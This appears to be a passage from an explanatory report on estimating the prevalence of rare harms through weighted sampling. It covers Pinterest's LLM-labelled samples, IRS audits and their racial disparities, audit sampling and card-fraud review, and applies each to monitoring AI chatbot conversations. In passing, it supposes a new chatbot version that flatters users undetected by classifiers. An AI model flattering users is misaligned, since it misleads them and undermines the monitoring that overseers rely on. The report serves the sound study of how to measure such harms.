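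The third column is based on the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted draws would be worth as much as the actual sample. With $a_i = C_i/p_i$, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

If every $a_i$ is the same, the effective sample size equals the number of draws. In the example of four Pins, the 30 draws have an effective sample size of about 13 because the recipe and the garden photo make up most of the sum.

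Raising $\gamma$ makes the weights more uneven. When $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, a sampled Pin with a score of 0.1 counts ten times as much as one with a score of 1. When $\gamma$ is 2, it counts a hundred times as much, and when $\gamma$ is 4, ten thousand times. A handful of low-scoring Pins then determine the result, and the 10,000 labels give about as much precision as 100 would.

Effective sample size falls as soon as $\gamma$ rises above zero, so a company that looked only at this measure would never use the risk score. The interval still narrows at first because the estimate depends mostly on the violating Pins, which tend to have high scores and therefore small, similar weights. Harmless Pins affect only the denominator. Dobi and colleagues give a rule of thumb in which the interval's width is proportional to $\sqrt{\theta/\text{ESS}}$. Applied to their simulation, it would predict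 an interval about 50% wider at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$, but the interval was much narrower. Their practical advice is better. They recommend using the smallest $\gamma$ that brings in enough violating items and keeping a margin of effective sample size.

The simulation also assumes a good classifier. Fewer than one in a thousand of its violating items scored below 0.2, the average score for harmless items. In the invented example of a million conversations, 15% of the harmful ones had low scores, which is why the 700/200/100 split gave a worse estimate than uniform sampling. Companies whose classifiers miss coded language or new kinds of harm can expect a smaller gain than in the simulation, or none.

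### When the risk score gets worse

Classifiers become less accurate as people change what they post. To test the effect, Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores of violating and harmless items harder to tell apart and kept $\gamma$ at 1. With moderately worse scores, the violating share of the sample fell from 1.9% to 1.2% and the interval widened by 27%. With much worse scores, the share fell to 0.8% and the interval widened by 63%. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth throughout.

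The estimate remains valid whether or not the scores are accurate, because the company knows each item's chance of selection. Even the worst scores gave an interval about 12% narrower than ignoring the score would have. If a company only counted flags, a failing classifier could make violations appear to fall.

In this test, effective sample size did not show that the scores had worsened. It was 43% of the sample at the start and 49% with the worst scores, so Pinterest also monitors how many violating Pins each sample contains. When it replaces the scoring model, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that their estimates agree.

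The interval widens only if the sample still includes some of the violations that now score lower. Unless $\varepsilon$ is large enough to set a meaningful floor on sampling probabilities, most samples would miss a new kind of harm that scores close to zero, and the interval would be misleadingly narrow, as in the low-score stratum of the invented example.

### When the labels are wrong

Pinterest can draw large samples because a language model does most of the labelling. The model receives the image or video frames, the title and the written policy, and returns a label with a short reason. The system labels more than a million items a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers did, at roughly 5% of the cost per label. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for a policy area, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next.

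For the invented million conversations, the same number of labels, 100,000, would reduce the standard error to about 50. The best allocation of 1,000 reviews gave a standard error of 535 around a true total of 1,000. But if the labeller wrongly marked 0.1% of harmless conversations as harmful, it would add about 1,000 to the estimate, and a larger sample would not remove that error.

Let $r$ be the share of violating items that the labeller recognises and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly marks. The measured prevalence is then

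$$\theta_L = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

If the true rate is 0.1%, $r$ is 90% and $f$ is 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%. About half of the positive labels are false, and the estimate is 90% too high. Missed violations matter less at low rates because they can't lower the estimate by more than the share missed, while false positives can make it many times too high.

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

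$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}$$

In this example it gives $(0.19\% - 0.1\%)/(90\% - 0.1\%)$, or 0.1%, which is correct. But the company has to know $f$ very precisely. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless items and find that the labeller marked ten as violating. That puts $f$ at 0.1%, with a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. The corrected prevalence could then be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.17%, even before counting sampling error. If they check only 1,000 and find two errors, the corrected prevalence is below zero.

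The correction also becomes unstable when $r$ and $f$ are close together, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). It fails completely if the labeller finds nothing, because no correction can estimate what the labeller missed from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem with an automated judge of conversations in which AI agents carry out transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns, and in one set of conversations it flagged none.

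Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and monitors the labeller's error rates separately. This is reasonable when $f$ is far below the measured prevalence, but it may not be for the rarest harms.

### How people check the automated labeller

Pinterest's policy experts label a reference collection called the gold set, and the company uses a labelling model only if it does well enough on that set. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then checks for two kinds of decline. It tests the model on the newest items in the gold set to see whether the model still labels well as content changes. It also reruns the model on an old, fixed version of the set. If those results change, the likely cause is a technical fault or an unannounced change to the model.

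The gold set shows that models can make very different errors. On adult content, Gemini 2.5 Pro with one set of instructions recognised 22.5 percentage points more of the violating items than a single non-expert reviewer, but its false-positive rate was 47.7 points higher. In a later test by Dobi and colleagues, a majority vote of three model labels did almost as well overall as one reviewer. In one policy area, it missed more violations than the reviewer but raised fewer false alarms. A vote of three people did better than both the model vote and the single reviewer.

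Using these false-positive rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula would be misleading, because the gold set contains many difficult cases and about as many violating items as harmless ones, while most Pins that people see are easy to recognise as harmless. To measure the error rates that affect the daily estimate, Pinterest has people review a random subset of the daily sample and weights their findings as in the main estimate. It devotes most of these checks to harmless items, because a small $f$ is the hardest quantity to measure.

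People could remove false positives with less work by reading every item the labeller marked as violating. In a uniform sample of 100,000 items, with the error rates above, the labeller would mark about 190, of which only 90 would be real violations. People would have to repeat this review for every sample, because the share of false labels depends on how common violations are. They would also not see the ten violations the labeller missed.

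Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tested a related idea on search results in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*. They grouped items by a model's label and simulated having people check some from each group. This method needed up to 85% fewer human labels than checking items at random to estimate how well the model agreed with people.

Average error rates can still hide a pattern in the errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that language models labelling forum comments made it look as if addressing someone as "you" caused discussions to escalate. Correcting for the models' measured error rates didn't remove this apparent effect. The same bias didn't appear in chatbot dialogues, but a labeller could have other biases there, for example with role-play or dialect.

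Human labels can shift too. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase to changes in how the company trained and organised its reviewers. To check whether prevalence has really changed, a company can have reviewers relabel part of an old sample after such a change.

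### Why reports and prevalence differ

Across Pinterest's policy areas, prevalence correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues point out that people often don't report content they were looking for, and that rare violations produce too few reports to show a trend. Facebook (2019) gave a similar reason for publishing prevalence. Counts of reports and removals leave out harmful content that nobody has detected or reported, which may be much of the harmful content people see. The link between reports and prevalence is probably even weaker in private chats, which have no bystanders to report violations.

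### Using the same labels to compare versions

Pinterest also uses its daily labels to judge experiments in which different users see different versions of the service. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, explain the method. They divide the classifier scores into bands and use the labelled sample to estimate the violating share in each. For any group of users $S$, the estimate is

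$$\hat{\theta}(S) = \sum_b c_b(S)\,\hat{\theta}_b$$

where $c_b(S)$ is the share of the group's views in band $b$ and $\hat{\theta}_b$ is the violating share of that band across the platform. This provides daily figures for about 100 experiments at no extra labelling cost. In roughly 300 checks, the method's 95% interval included the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time.

An AI company could compare two versions of a chatbot this way, but only for harms that its classifier recognises. The method assumes that a given score means the same thing in every group. If a new version flattered users in a way the classifier didn't notice, the comparison would show no change. To detect the flattery, the company would have to label a fresh sample of the new version's replies, as Pinterest does when it checks the method.

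### What changes when the items are chats

A popular Pin can have a million views, but a private chat usually has one viewer. If $C$ is 1 for every chat, $\nu$ has no effect, and the company has to decide how much each chat should count.

| Value of $C$ | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|
| 1 for each chat | Share of chats that are harmful |
| Number of replies in the chat | Share of replies that belong to harmful chats |
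| 1 divided by the user's number of chats | Average share of a user's chats that are harmful |

A company might also want one serious case to count for more than many minor ones. Reviewers could then rate severity instead of giving a yes-or-no label, and the company could base the sampling weights on a classifier's prediction of that rating. It would need a prediction because nobody knows a chat's severity until someone has judged it, whereas Pinterest has view counts in its logs before it draws the sample. Poor predictions would widen the confidence interval without biasing the estimate.

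Sampling in proportion to size also helps less with chats, because a label on a popular Pin applies to many views, while a label on a chat applies only to that chat. One sample can still serve many comparisons. Pinterest stores how many of each sampled Pin's views came from each country and part of the service, and an AI company could store each sampled chat's language or model version.

OpenAI has published rates of misbehavior for ChatGPT from uniform sampling. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, predicted how often an unreleased model would misbehave by having it write the next reply in real conversations. After the release, they measured the actual rates with the same automated graders. For GPT-5.4, the graders marked 110.2 replies in 100,000 as prohibited sexual content, 12.3 as sexual content involving minors and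 3.7 as prohibited self-harm content.

The last rate amounts to only 26 replies in a sample of 700,000, about the number OpenAI used for this check. A weighted sample of the same size would contain about 260 if it achieved a tenfold gain like Pinterest's. Williams and colleagues suggest such a method as a future step for rare harms, skewing the sample towards likely failures and then correcting for the skew.

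Label error is a serious problem at rates this low. A grader that wrongly marked one harmless reply in 27,000 could produce the entire self-harm figure. To rule that out, by the rule of three, people would have to check about 81,000 harmless replies and find no false positives. Reading the 26 marked replies would show much sooner how many were marked correctly.

The sample also left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out of model improvement. Their inclusion probability was zero, so weighting can't correct for their absence. If people with something to hide prefer Temporary Chats, the true rates could be higher than the estimates.

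The hardest part of applying Pinterest's method to chats is their private context. Pinterest's labeller can judge most Pins from the image and title, but a chat may make sense only as a whole, and sometimes only to someone who knows the user's circumstances. People checking the labels would have to read private conversations, and measuring a small false-positive rate would mean reading mostly harmless ones. Meta's *Prevalence* says the company leaves private messages out of its estimates, which avoids this problem, but an AI company that did the same would have almost nothing left to measure.

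### Labels that lead to no action

Pinterest uses the labels only for measurement, not to remove Pins or penalise the people who posted them. The labelling model is separate from the enforcement classifiers, so changing an enforcement threshold doesn't change what counts as a violation in the measurement. However, experts study violating Pins that attract many views and keep reappearing in the samples, and what they learn about new threats can inform enforcement.

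Under a similar rule for chats, users drawn at random would risk some privacy but not their accounts. The rule would be hard to keep in every case. If someone checking labels found a plan to attack a school, few people would want them to record the label and do nothing else. A company could make an exception for imminent danger without biasing the estimate, since it would already have drawn the sample. But it would have to tell users about the exception in advance, and some would then avoid the subject or move to chats that the sample leaves out.

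## Tax audits: how the IRS chooses returns and whom it over-selects

Pinterest uses a sample to measure violations and separate classifiers to act on them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long divided its tax audits in a similar way. It chooses most of the returns it audits because something in them suggests that the taxpayer owes more, and it chooses a few at random to measure how much tax goes unpaid nationally. Researchers have used the random audits to investigate why Black taxpayers were selected far more often for the non-random ones, even though the IRS doesn't record race.

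### Targeted audits and random audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IRS carried out 780,627 "operational" audits for tax year 2014, covering about 0.53% of individual returns. The agency chooses these returns by several methods, including simple rules, examiners' judgment and risk scores. Most operational audits examine only particular items.

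The IRS's National Research Program has typically added about 15,000 random audits a year. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS divides taxpayers into strata by income and the tax credits they claim, then draws returns at random from each stratum. Examiners check each selected return almost line by line. If a stratum holds 2 million returns and examiners find an average of $900 in unpaid tax on the 1,000 they check, the IRS can estimate that the whole stratum owes $1.8 billion more.

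These audits supply much of the official estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people and businesses owe and what they pay on time. The gap averaged $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024).

Examiners miss some unpaid tax even when they check every line. The IRS adjusts for this statistically, using differences in examiners' skill and experience, and the adjustment raises its estimate of individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. Nearly half of that estimate is tax that no examiner found. Reviewers reading random chats would also miss some harm. A company could give each reviewer a similar random sample and compare how much harm they find, but this wouldn't reveal harm that they all miss.

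The random audits also train one of the main risk scores, the Discriminant Function, which raises the chance of an operational audit for returns likely to need a large correction. The IRS doesn't train this score on operational audits. This protects the score from feedback bias but leaves most audit results out of the training data. In simulations, Henderson and colleagues found that adding returns not chosen at random improved the predictions.

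### What random audits cost

When Henderson and colleagues drew returns at random from the programme's data, 53% of the audits led to a correction of less than $200. At 15,000 audits a year, that means about 8,000 people go through a full examination that changes their tax by less than $200. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), a watchdog within the IRS, calls these taxpayers "guinea pigs". They lose time, may have to pay someone to represent them, and can suffer distress or damage to their reputation. At a 1995 congressional hearing on the programme's predecessor, one proposal was to compensate the people selected.

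Random review burdens a chat user much less than a random audit burdens a taxpayer, because the user has no documents to find and usually never learns of the review. But users who don't know about the reviews can't complain if a company does too many.

The results of random audits arrive slowly. The IRS published its estimate of the tax gap for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. It has also projected a gap of $688 billion for 2021, but that projection assumes people complied at the same rates as in the earlier years, so it can't show whether compliance has changed.

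By 2024 the IRS was testing AI models to choose returns for its research audits more efficiently. It then lost about 27% of its staff in fiscal 2025, and audit revenue fell 35%, from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). The agency opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. These totals don't separate random audits from operational ones, so they don't show how much the research programme has shrunk.

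GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS division that estimates the tax gap lost 63 employees who worked on AI. IRS officials also warned that fewer audits may leave the agency without enough data to train new selection models or retrain old ones, for example when a new tax law changes how people behave.

### Estimating a racial gap without data on race

Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name $F$, surname $S$ and neighbourhood $G$:

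$$\Pr(B \mid F,S,G) \propto \Pr(B)\,\Pr(F \mid B)\,\Pr(S \mid B)\,\Pr(G \mid B)$$

The probabilities come from census and mortgage data. Multiplying them assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true. The researchers got similar results when they used neighbourhood alone.

They then estimated the difference in audit rates in two ways. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have 1,000 taxpayers each. One is 80% Black and the other is 20% Black. The IRS audits 28 people in the first and 14 in the second.

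The first method splits each audit according to these probabilities, so an audit in the first neighbourhood counts as 0.8 of an audit of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of an audit of someone else. This gives audit rates of 2.52% for Black taxpayers and 1.68% for everyone else, a difference of 0.84 percentage points. The second method draws a straight line through the two neighbourhoods' audit rates and extends it to neighbourhoods that are 0% and 100% Black, which gives a difference of 2.33 points.

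Suppose the IRS audited 3.2% of Black taxpayers and 1.2% of others in the first neighbourhood, and 3% and 1% in the second. The true difference is 2.12 percentage points. The first method's estimate is too low because it assigns some of the Black taxpayers' audits to their neighbours. The second method's estimate is too high because it treats the extra audit risk that everyone in the first neighbourhood faces as an effect of race. The true difference lies between the two estimates as long as the errors run in these directions. Elzayn and colleagues confirmed that the errors did so, using about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina voters who had stated their race.

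Nationwide, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points.

About 70% of the racial gap in audit rates arose because the IRS audited Black taxpayers who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes, more often than other claimants. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited. About a fifth of the gap arose because the IRS audits EITC claimants more than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit.

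### What the algorithm looked for

An automated programme called the Dependent Database picked about three quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited, and no examiner reviewed its choices. It didn't use race as an input. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, so larger underpayments don't explain their higher audit rate.

To test other selection rules, Elzayn and colleagues treated the random audits as if they were the whole population, since they knew what examiners had found on every return. They ranked the EITC returns by several criteria and selected the top 1.45%, the same share that the IRS audited. (The audit rates below come from the first method, so they probably understate the gap.)

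| Returns selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Selected returns with an underpayment | Average underpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Largest underpayments | 0.74% | 1.63% | 100% | $22,578 |
| Largest predicted underpayments | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90% | $10,164 |
| Largest credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | 100% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89% | $5,952 |

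A rule that targets all unpaid tax selects fewer Black claimants than others, while one that targets wrongly claimed credits selects more. The IRS had publicly described its programme as a search for wrongly claimed credits. One of the two prediction models finds 70% more unpaid tax per audit than the other, and their racial gaps run in opposite directions. An agency that looked only at yield would consider the models equally good, because their yields are 90% and 89%.

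The reason is that Black taxpayers and others tend to make different errors. About 27% of Black claimants claimed a child or other dependent who didn't meet the rules, compared with 16% of other claimants. These errors produce large overclaims, but an overclaim can't exceed the maximum credit. Hidden business income has no such limit, and the people who hid the most were disproportionately not Black.

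The IRS can also choose to predict either whether a return has an error or how much tax is missing. In a 2023 working paper, Elzayn and colleagues wrote that minimising the "no-change rate", the share of audits that find nothing, tended to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers. The 2024 version doesn't support this as an explanation for the racial gap in audit rates. Predicting whether a return had an error shifted selection towards Black claimants when the model looked for any unpaid tax, but away from them when it looked for wrongly claimed credits, which is what the IRS looked for.

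### Cheap audits and uneven errors

The IRS spent an average of $23 auditing an EITC return without substantial business income, and $370 auditing one with it. It does most of the cheaper audits by letter. If the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim, although silence doesn't prove that the claim was wrong.

If the IRS targeted total unpaid tax instead, 93% of the EITC returns it audited would report substantial business income, up from 3%. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but examiners could audit far fewer returns, since one complex audit costs as much as 16 simple ones. Elzayn and colleagues also simulated a switch in which the number of complex audits could not increase. This selected more Black claimants than an unrestricted switch, but fewer than the IRS actually selected, so a shortage of money for complex audits can explain only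 part of the gap.

Prediction errors explain another part of the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants. If the IRS could identify the largest credit overclaims perfectly, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points, compared with the actual 1.96. The researchers' prediction model produced a gap of 1.75. Among claimants who weren't the largest overclaimers, the model wrongly selected 2.2% of Black claimants and 0.9% of others. Among the largest overclaimers, it missed 72% of Black claimants and 82% of others.

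Missing records may contribute to such errors. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's identity was missing for 54% of the children Black taxpayers claimed, compared with 37% for other taxpayers. This makes it harder for the IRS to confirm that a Black father is entitled to the credit. When the researchers removed from their model six inputs that differed markedly by race, the model performed about as well and the gap was much smaller.

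### The IRS response

In a May 2023 letter to the Senate, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel accepted that the agency may have been auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. That September, the IRS (2023) announced that it would substantially reduce the audits it conducts by letter of claims for the EITC and several other credits. It had also changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and it planned two pilots of other selection methods.

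Cutting the number of audits reduces the gap in percentage points but doesn't make selection among claimants fairer. If the IRS halved the 2014 rates, to 1.5% for Black claimants and 0.52% for other claimants, Black claimants would still be almost three times as likely to face an audit.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed the changes in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS had introduced a new scoring model and filled in many missing parental records, but fathers' records were still incomplete, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers. It was also piloting audits of business expenses by mail, which could make it cheaper to look for problems other than credit errors. But the IRS had no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap in audits. It agreed to set measures and monitor the demographics of its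 audits every year.

GAO's *Tax Enforcement* found that the IRS regularly reviewed its automated selection system but didn't check for unintended bias in the data and assumptions behind it.

The Trump administration put the Treasury's Equity Hub staff on leave in January 2025, and its order ending federal diversity programmes likely stalled efforts to correct the bias, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025).

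### Raising revenue and measuring it with the same audits

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a test population. Each year, a program could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 items of information about each. The program received the results only after a delay, as the IRS does, so its first two years of choices were random.

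Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first predicts the underpayment $\hat r$ on each return. It then converts the prediction into a weight, for example with

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\hat r-\kappa)}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the 600th-highest prediction. A small $\alpha$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a large one strongly favours the riskiest returns. The program groups returns with similar weights into bins. For each audit, it picks a bin with a probability proportional to the bin's average weight, then a return at random from that bin. Every return therefore has a known inclusion probability, and Horvitz–Thompson weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the average underpayment. The program can also set a minimum probability for each bin, which works as a random floor.

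The table shows the tax each method found over the nine years and the error in its population estimates. Bias is the average error, and scatter is the standard deviation across 20 runs.

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Scatter | Corrections under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
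| 10% random, estimate from those only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found about $2 million (5%) less tax than choosing the returns with the highest predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. Its estimates are correct on average, but a single one could easily be off by a third. Another setting reduced the scatter to 24.5% but found a further $1 million less.

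Combining bias and scatter (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical error of 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling and 19% for following the highest predictions. The error is about 10% for the model with 10% random audits, compared with 15% for auditing entirely at random. Henderson and colleagues still consider such model-based estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. An AI company has more freedom to use them, but it would need to check them against its random reviews. The experiment had only 60 random audits a year, too few for a precise check.

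The methods that found more unpaid tax also selected people with higher incomes and led to fewer audits of compliant taxpayers. These results come from line-by-line audits, so the gains might differ in operational audits, which are narrower. The simulation also doesn't measure whether people would change how they evade tax in response to these methods.

### The same choices in chat review

A chat classifier can over-select a group without making mistakes or using any label for the group. Suppose two communities have 1,000 users each. In the first, 60 users have broken a minor rule, for example with explicit role-play, and 2 others have planned serious harm. In the second, 30 have broken a minor rule and 6 others have planned serious harm. A classifier that perfectly predicts any violation selects 62 people from the first community and 36 from the second, while one that perfectly predicts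 severe harm selects 2 and 6. The company's choice of what to predict therefore determines which community's chats it reads more.

The time a review takes can have the same effect. If a minor case takes two minutes to judge and a serious one takes half an hour, a reviewer can close 30 minor cases or 2 serious ones in an hour. A manager who rewards reviewers for the number of cases they close will push them towards the first community, even if company policy is to prioritize severe harm. Weighting each case by its severity would correct this, provided the company sets the severity ratings without regard to how long a review takes.

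These effects would come on top of classifier errors, such as false alarms on particular dialects, and the extra false flags that heavy users receive.

### Comparing errors between groups

To check for such errors, a company needs two rates for each group $g$:

$$\text{false flags}_g = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless}, g), \qquad \text{missed harm}_g = \Pr(\text{no flag} \mid \text{harmful}, g)$$

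A random sample within each group provides both, because reviewers judge the chats whether or not the classifier flagged them.

Measuring false flags takes far less reading than measuring missed harm. Reviewers can read a random sample of a group's flagged chats, estimate how many of the group's flags are false, and divide by the group's total number of chats, which is close to the number of harmless ones because almost all chats are harmless. To measure missed harm, they need a sample with enough harmful chats in it. If 0.1% of chats are harmful, a random sample would need about 100,000 chats from each group to include 100 harmful ones. The IRS has a much easier task because about a quarter of EITC payments are improper.

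The company also has to know which group each user belongs to. It may already record language and country, but probably not race or religion, and users may not answer if asked. Daniel Ho, a researcher on both tax studies, said response rates plummeted at some agencies that made such questions voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*.

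Inferring a user's group from their messages would be intrusive and could distort the result. If a dialect word raises both the estimated probability that a user is Black and the classifier's risk score, the straight-line method will exaggerate the racial gap. To measure the exaggeration, the company would need self-reported race for some users, which the tax researchers had for some taxpayers in North Carolina.

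A chat company could also limit access to this information the way the tax study did. Treasury economists matched names to voter records in a separate, secure system and gave the other researchers only anonymised results. Werfel promised that the IRS would use inferred race only to study past audits, never to choose whom to audit. A chat company could make a similar promise, but it would still have to create a sensitive record about each user it studied.

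## Financial audits and card fraud: checking what was not selected

The IRS keeps its random audits separate from the ones meant to recover money. Auditors of company accounts can combine the two aims in one sample because they know how much money each record involves before they open it. One common method, monetary unit sampling, gives every dollar in an account the same chance of selection, so larger balances are more likely to be in the sample.

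### Drawing dollars instead of records

Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $10 million, and the auditor can tolerate overstatements of up to $300,000 in total. For 95% confidence, the auditor uses a factor of 3.0, which comes from the rule of three:

$$\text{interval} = \frac{300{,}000}{3.0} = 100{,}000 \qquad \text{selections} = \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 100$$

The auditor lists the balances with a running total, picks a random dollar among the first 100,000, and then takes every hundred-thousandth dollar after it. If the random start is the 37,000th dollar, the top of the list might look like this:

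| Customer | Balance | Running total | Selected dollars | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $20,000 | none | 20% |
| B | $250,000 | $270,000 | 37,000th, 137,000th, 237,000th | 100% |
| C | $5,000 | $275,000 | none | 5% |
| D | $70,000 | $345,000 | 337,000th | 70% |

A balance's chance of being selected is its size divided by the interval between selected dollars. With an interval of $100,000, any balance of that size or more is certain to be selected, because it can't fit between two selected dollars.

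If the auditor finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the total overstatement is at most $300,000. Suppose they instead find that one $20,000 balance should have been $15,000. That balance had a 20% chance of selection, so its $5,000 error gets a weight of 5, giving an estimated overstatement of $25,000 for the whole account. The upper limit rises to about $344,000, which is more than the auditor can tolerate, so the account needs more work.

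In its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), compared how seven large firms calculate sample sizes. Staff entered the same high-risk case, with a population of £31.5 million and a limit of £1.2 million, into each firm's software. The resulting sample sizes ranged from 71 to 79 items, and the formula above gives 79.

Auditors take smaller samples from safer accounts. The firms generally wanted 90% to 95% confidence for the riskiest balances but 70% for medium-risk ones. At 70%, the factor is 1.2, and the sample in the example shrinks from 100 to 40. Firms also allow smaller samples when other checks have already provided some assurance. The FRC found that audit teams often overestimated this assurance, usually without explaining it, and took samples too small to support a conclusion. An AI company would make a similar mistake if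 it read very few low-scoring chats because it assumed its classifier was accurate, since it needs to read those chats to check that assumption.

### What judgement can't support

Auditors of companies listed in the United States may also choose items because they are unusual, risk-prone or above a certain amount. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1105* allows this but states that the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". The same limit applies to a team that reads only its highest-scoring chats.

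The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, says every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected. Auditors can still examine every item that is too important to leave to sampling. They then sample the remaining items, project the sample's errors onto that remainder, and add the errors from the items they examined in full. A chat company could likewise read every transcript in the top stratum and a random sample from the others.

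Haphazard selection differs from random selection in that nobody can work out the inclusion probabilities afterwards. The FRC saw audits where the selection was documented as "random" but staff had picked items without any structured method. A reviewer who scrolls through a list of chats and opens a few is also sampling haphazardly.

GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) requires auditors of US federal agencies to count untested amounts as 100% overstated when they add up the possible error in a financial statement. This is workable because they leave only small amounts untested. If an AI company excluded 2% of its chats from review and counted them all as harmful, its upper limit on the share of harmful chats would be at least 2%, twenty times the base rate in the invented million conversations. That would be a poor estimate of the actual share, but it would show how much harm the exclusion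 could hide.

Monetary unit sampling, which selects records in proportion to their recorded value, is good at finding balances that are too high and poor at finding ones that are too low. A $1 million balance recorded as $100 has a 0.1% chance of selection, and a debt missing from the books has none. Sampling chats in proportion to a risk score has the same flaw, because a dangerous chat with a low score is unlikely to be selected. The PCAOB advises auditors to look for omissions in a different source, for example by checking later payments for bills that the company never recorded. For chats, that source could be user reports, messages from relatives or police inquiries.

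### A hundred cards a day

Card-fraud investigators have no time for a broad sample. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a typical system, based on one that their industrial partner used every day. It has five layers:

1. The payment terminal checks such things as the PIN and the available balance.
2. Simple rules block payments that are clearly fraudulent.
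3. Further rules, written by investigators, score the authorised payments. A purchase less than an hour after one on another continent might get a score of 0.95.
4. A classifier trained on past payments estimates the probability of fraud.
5. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest payments.

When a cardholder confirms a fraud, the card company blocks the card, and investigators usually check its other recent payments. The unit of review is therefore the card rather than the individual payment, much as a safety team might review a whole account after finding one dangerous chat.

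The researchers tested their methods on more than 75 million online payments, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check only 100 cards a day, so they considered yield the most meaningful measure. They also warned that investigators may start to ignore alerts if too many are false.

The classifier learns from two kinds of labels. Investigators provide labels within a day, but only for the cards they check. The rest arrive later, when customers dispute payments they didn't make. After a set period, the company counts every undisputed payment as genuine. The researchers assumed a delay of 7 days in most tests and 15 in others.

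### Feedback bias and how to reduce it

The investigators' labels are recent but unrepresentative. Suppose customers make 10,000 purchases of electronics abroad and 50 are fraudulent, a rate of 0.5%. Investigators check the 100 that the classifier scores highest and find 37 frauds. A new classifier trained on those 100 alone would estimate that 37% of such purchases are fraudulent, 74 times the true rate. Its training data would also omit the 13 frauds that investigators didn't check.

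A company could simply put both kinds of labels in one training set, but the late ones would greatly outnumber the investigators' labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on each kind and averaged their estimates:

$$P(\text{fraud}) = \alpha\,P_{\text{investigated}} + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{delayed}}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, and trying other values each day brought almost no improvement. The table shows results for one version of their method, using 15 days of labels. The last column gives the chance that the classifier ranks a random fraud above a random genuine payment.

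| Training labels | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2013 | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2014–15 | Ranking of all payments, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers, averaged | 35 | 37 | 0.94 |
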